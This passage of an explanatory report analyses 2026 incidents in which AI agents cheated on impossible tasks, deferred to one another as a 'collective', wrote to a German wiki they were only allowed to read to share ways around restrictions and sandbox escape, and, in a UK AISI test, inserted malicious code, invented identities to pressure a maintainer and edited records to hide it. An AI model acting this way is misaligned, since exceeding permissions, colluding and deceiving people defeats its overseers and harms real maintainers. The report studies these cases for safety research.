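Shared dispositions explain the first part well. Agents opened several boards separately, and OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been improvising them since at least May. Copies of a model facing the same kind of impossible task are likely to find the same workaround, just as two of them independently invented the mailbox. Anderson argues that this makes misbehaviour more dangerous even when it appears only in certain situations, because many copies may go wrong together. He also points out that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the board. Their peers may have encouraged a tendency they already had.

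Training is the most plausible explanation for the agents' loyalty to the group. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a directing agent. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. It would also explain why they took orders from unfamiliar agents and why KAM1196A wrote "We should obey collective". But METR did not investigate the training, and only a quarter of the 100 joiners mentioned an assignment.

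The evidence for peer influence is ambiguous. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The board clearly contributed by spreading this news, which made the attack more promising for every agent at once. It is less clear whether seeing others join also made agents more willing to take part.

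Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show some fresh agents a copy of the board that reports the discovery but shows nobody joining, and show others a board on which many agents are joining but nobody has made a discovery. They could also repeat the test with solvable tasks, and with a version of the model without subagent training. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI has since deactivated, but GPT-5.6 Sol is available for at least some of these tests.

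### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had used a public website in a similar way before the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that in late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found thousands of edits on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Clark quotes the researchers as explaining that the agents had a web-retrieval task and were allowed to read websites but not write on them. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and told Reuters it was unrelated to Hugging Face.

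tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May and became much more active in June, when they began to address one another. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, while Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits. That is about five messages per name, compared with about 53 per agent on the Hugging Face board. The difference may mean that the wiki's agents had less to say to one another, but it could also arise if agents changed their names. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell how many agents there were.

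As on Moltbook, the posts show what the agents wrote, but not what each had read or why it shared its answers. The purpose of the test is also uncertain, though Ars Technica says it was probably a test of hacking ability.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding others. These searches can find only public messages that are recognisable as agents' work, so the number of known sites is a minimum.

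### Deceiving real people in a British test

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different kind of deception in a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike the grader that OpenAI's agents imagined, the maintainer was a real person who could form a false belief. If the agent knew that, this was attempted deception in the full sense.

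AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent may have raised the count in several runs.

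Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and described the evidence so far as mixed. In separate incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, but was also willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Correcting a model's beliefs about its surroundings may therefore not be enough to prevent such behaviour.
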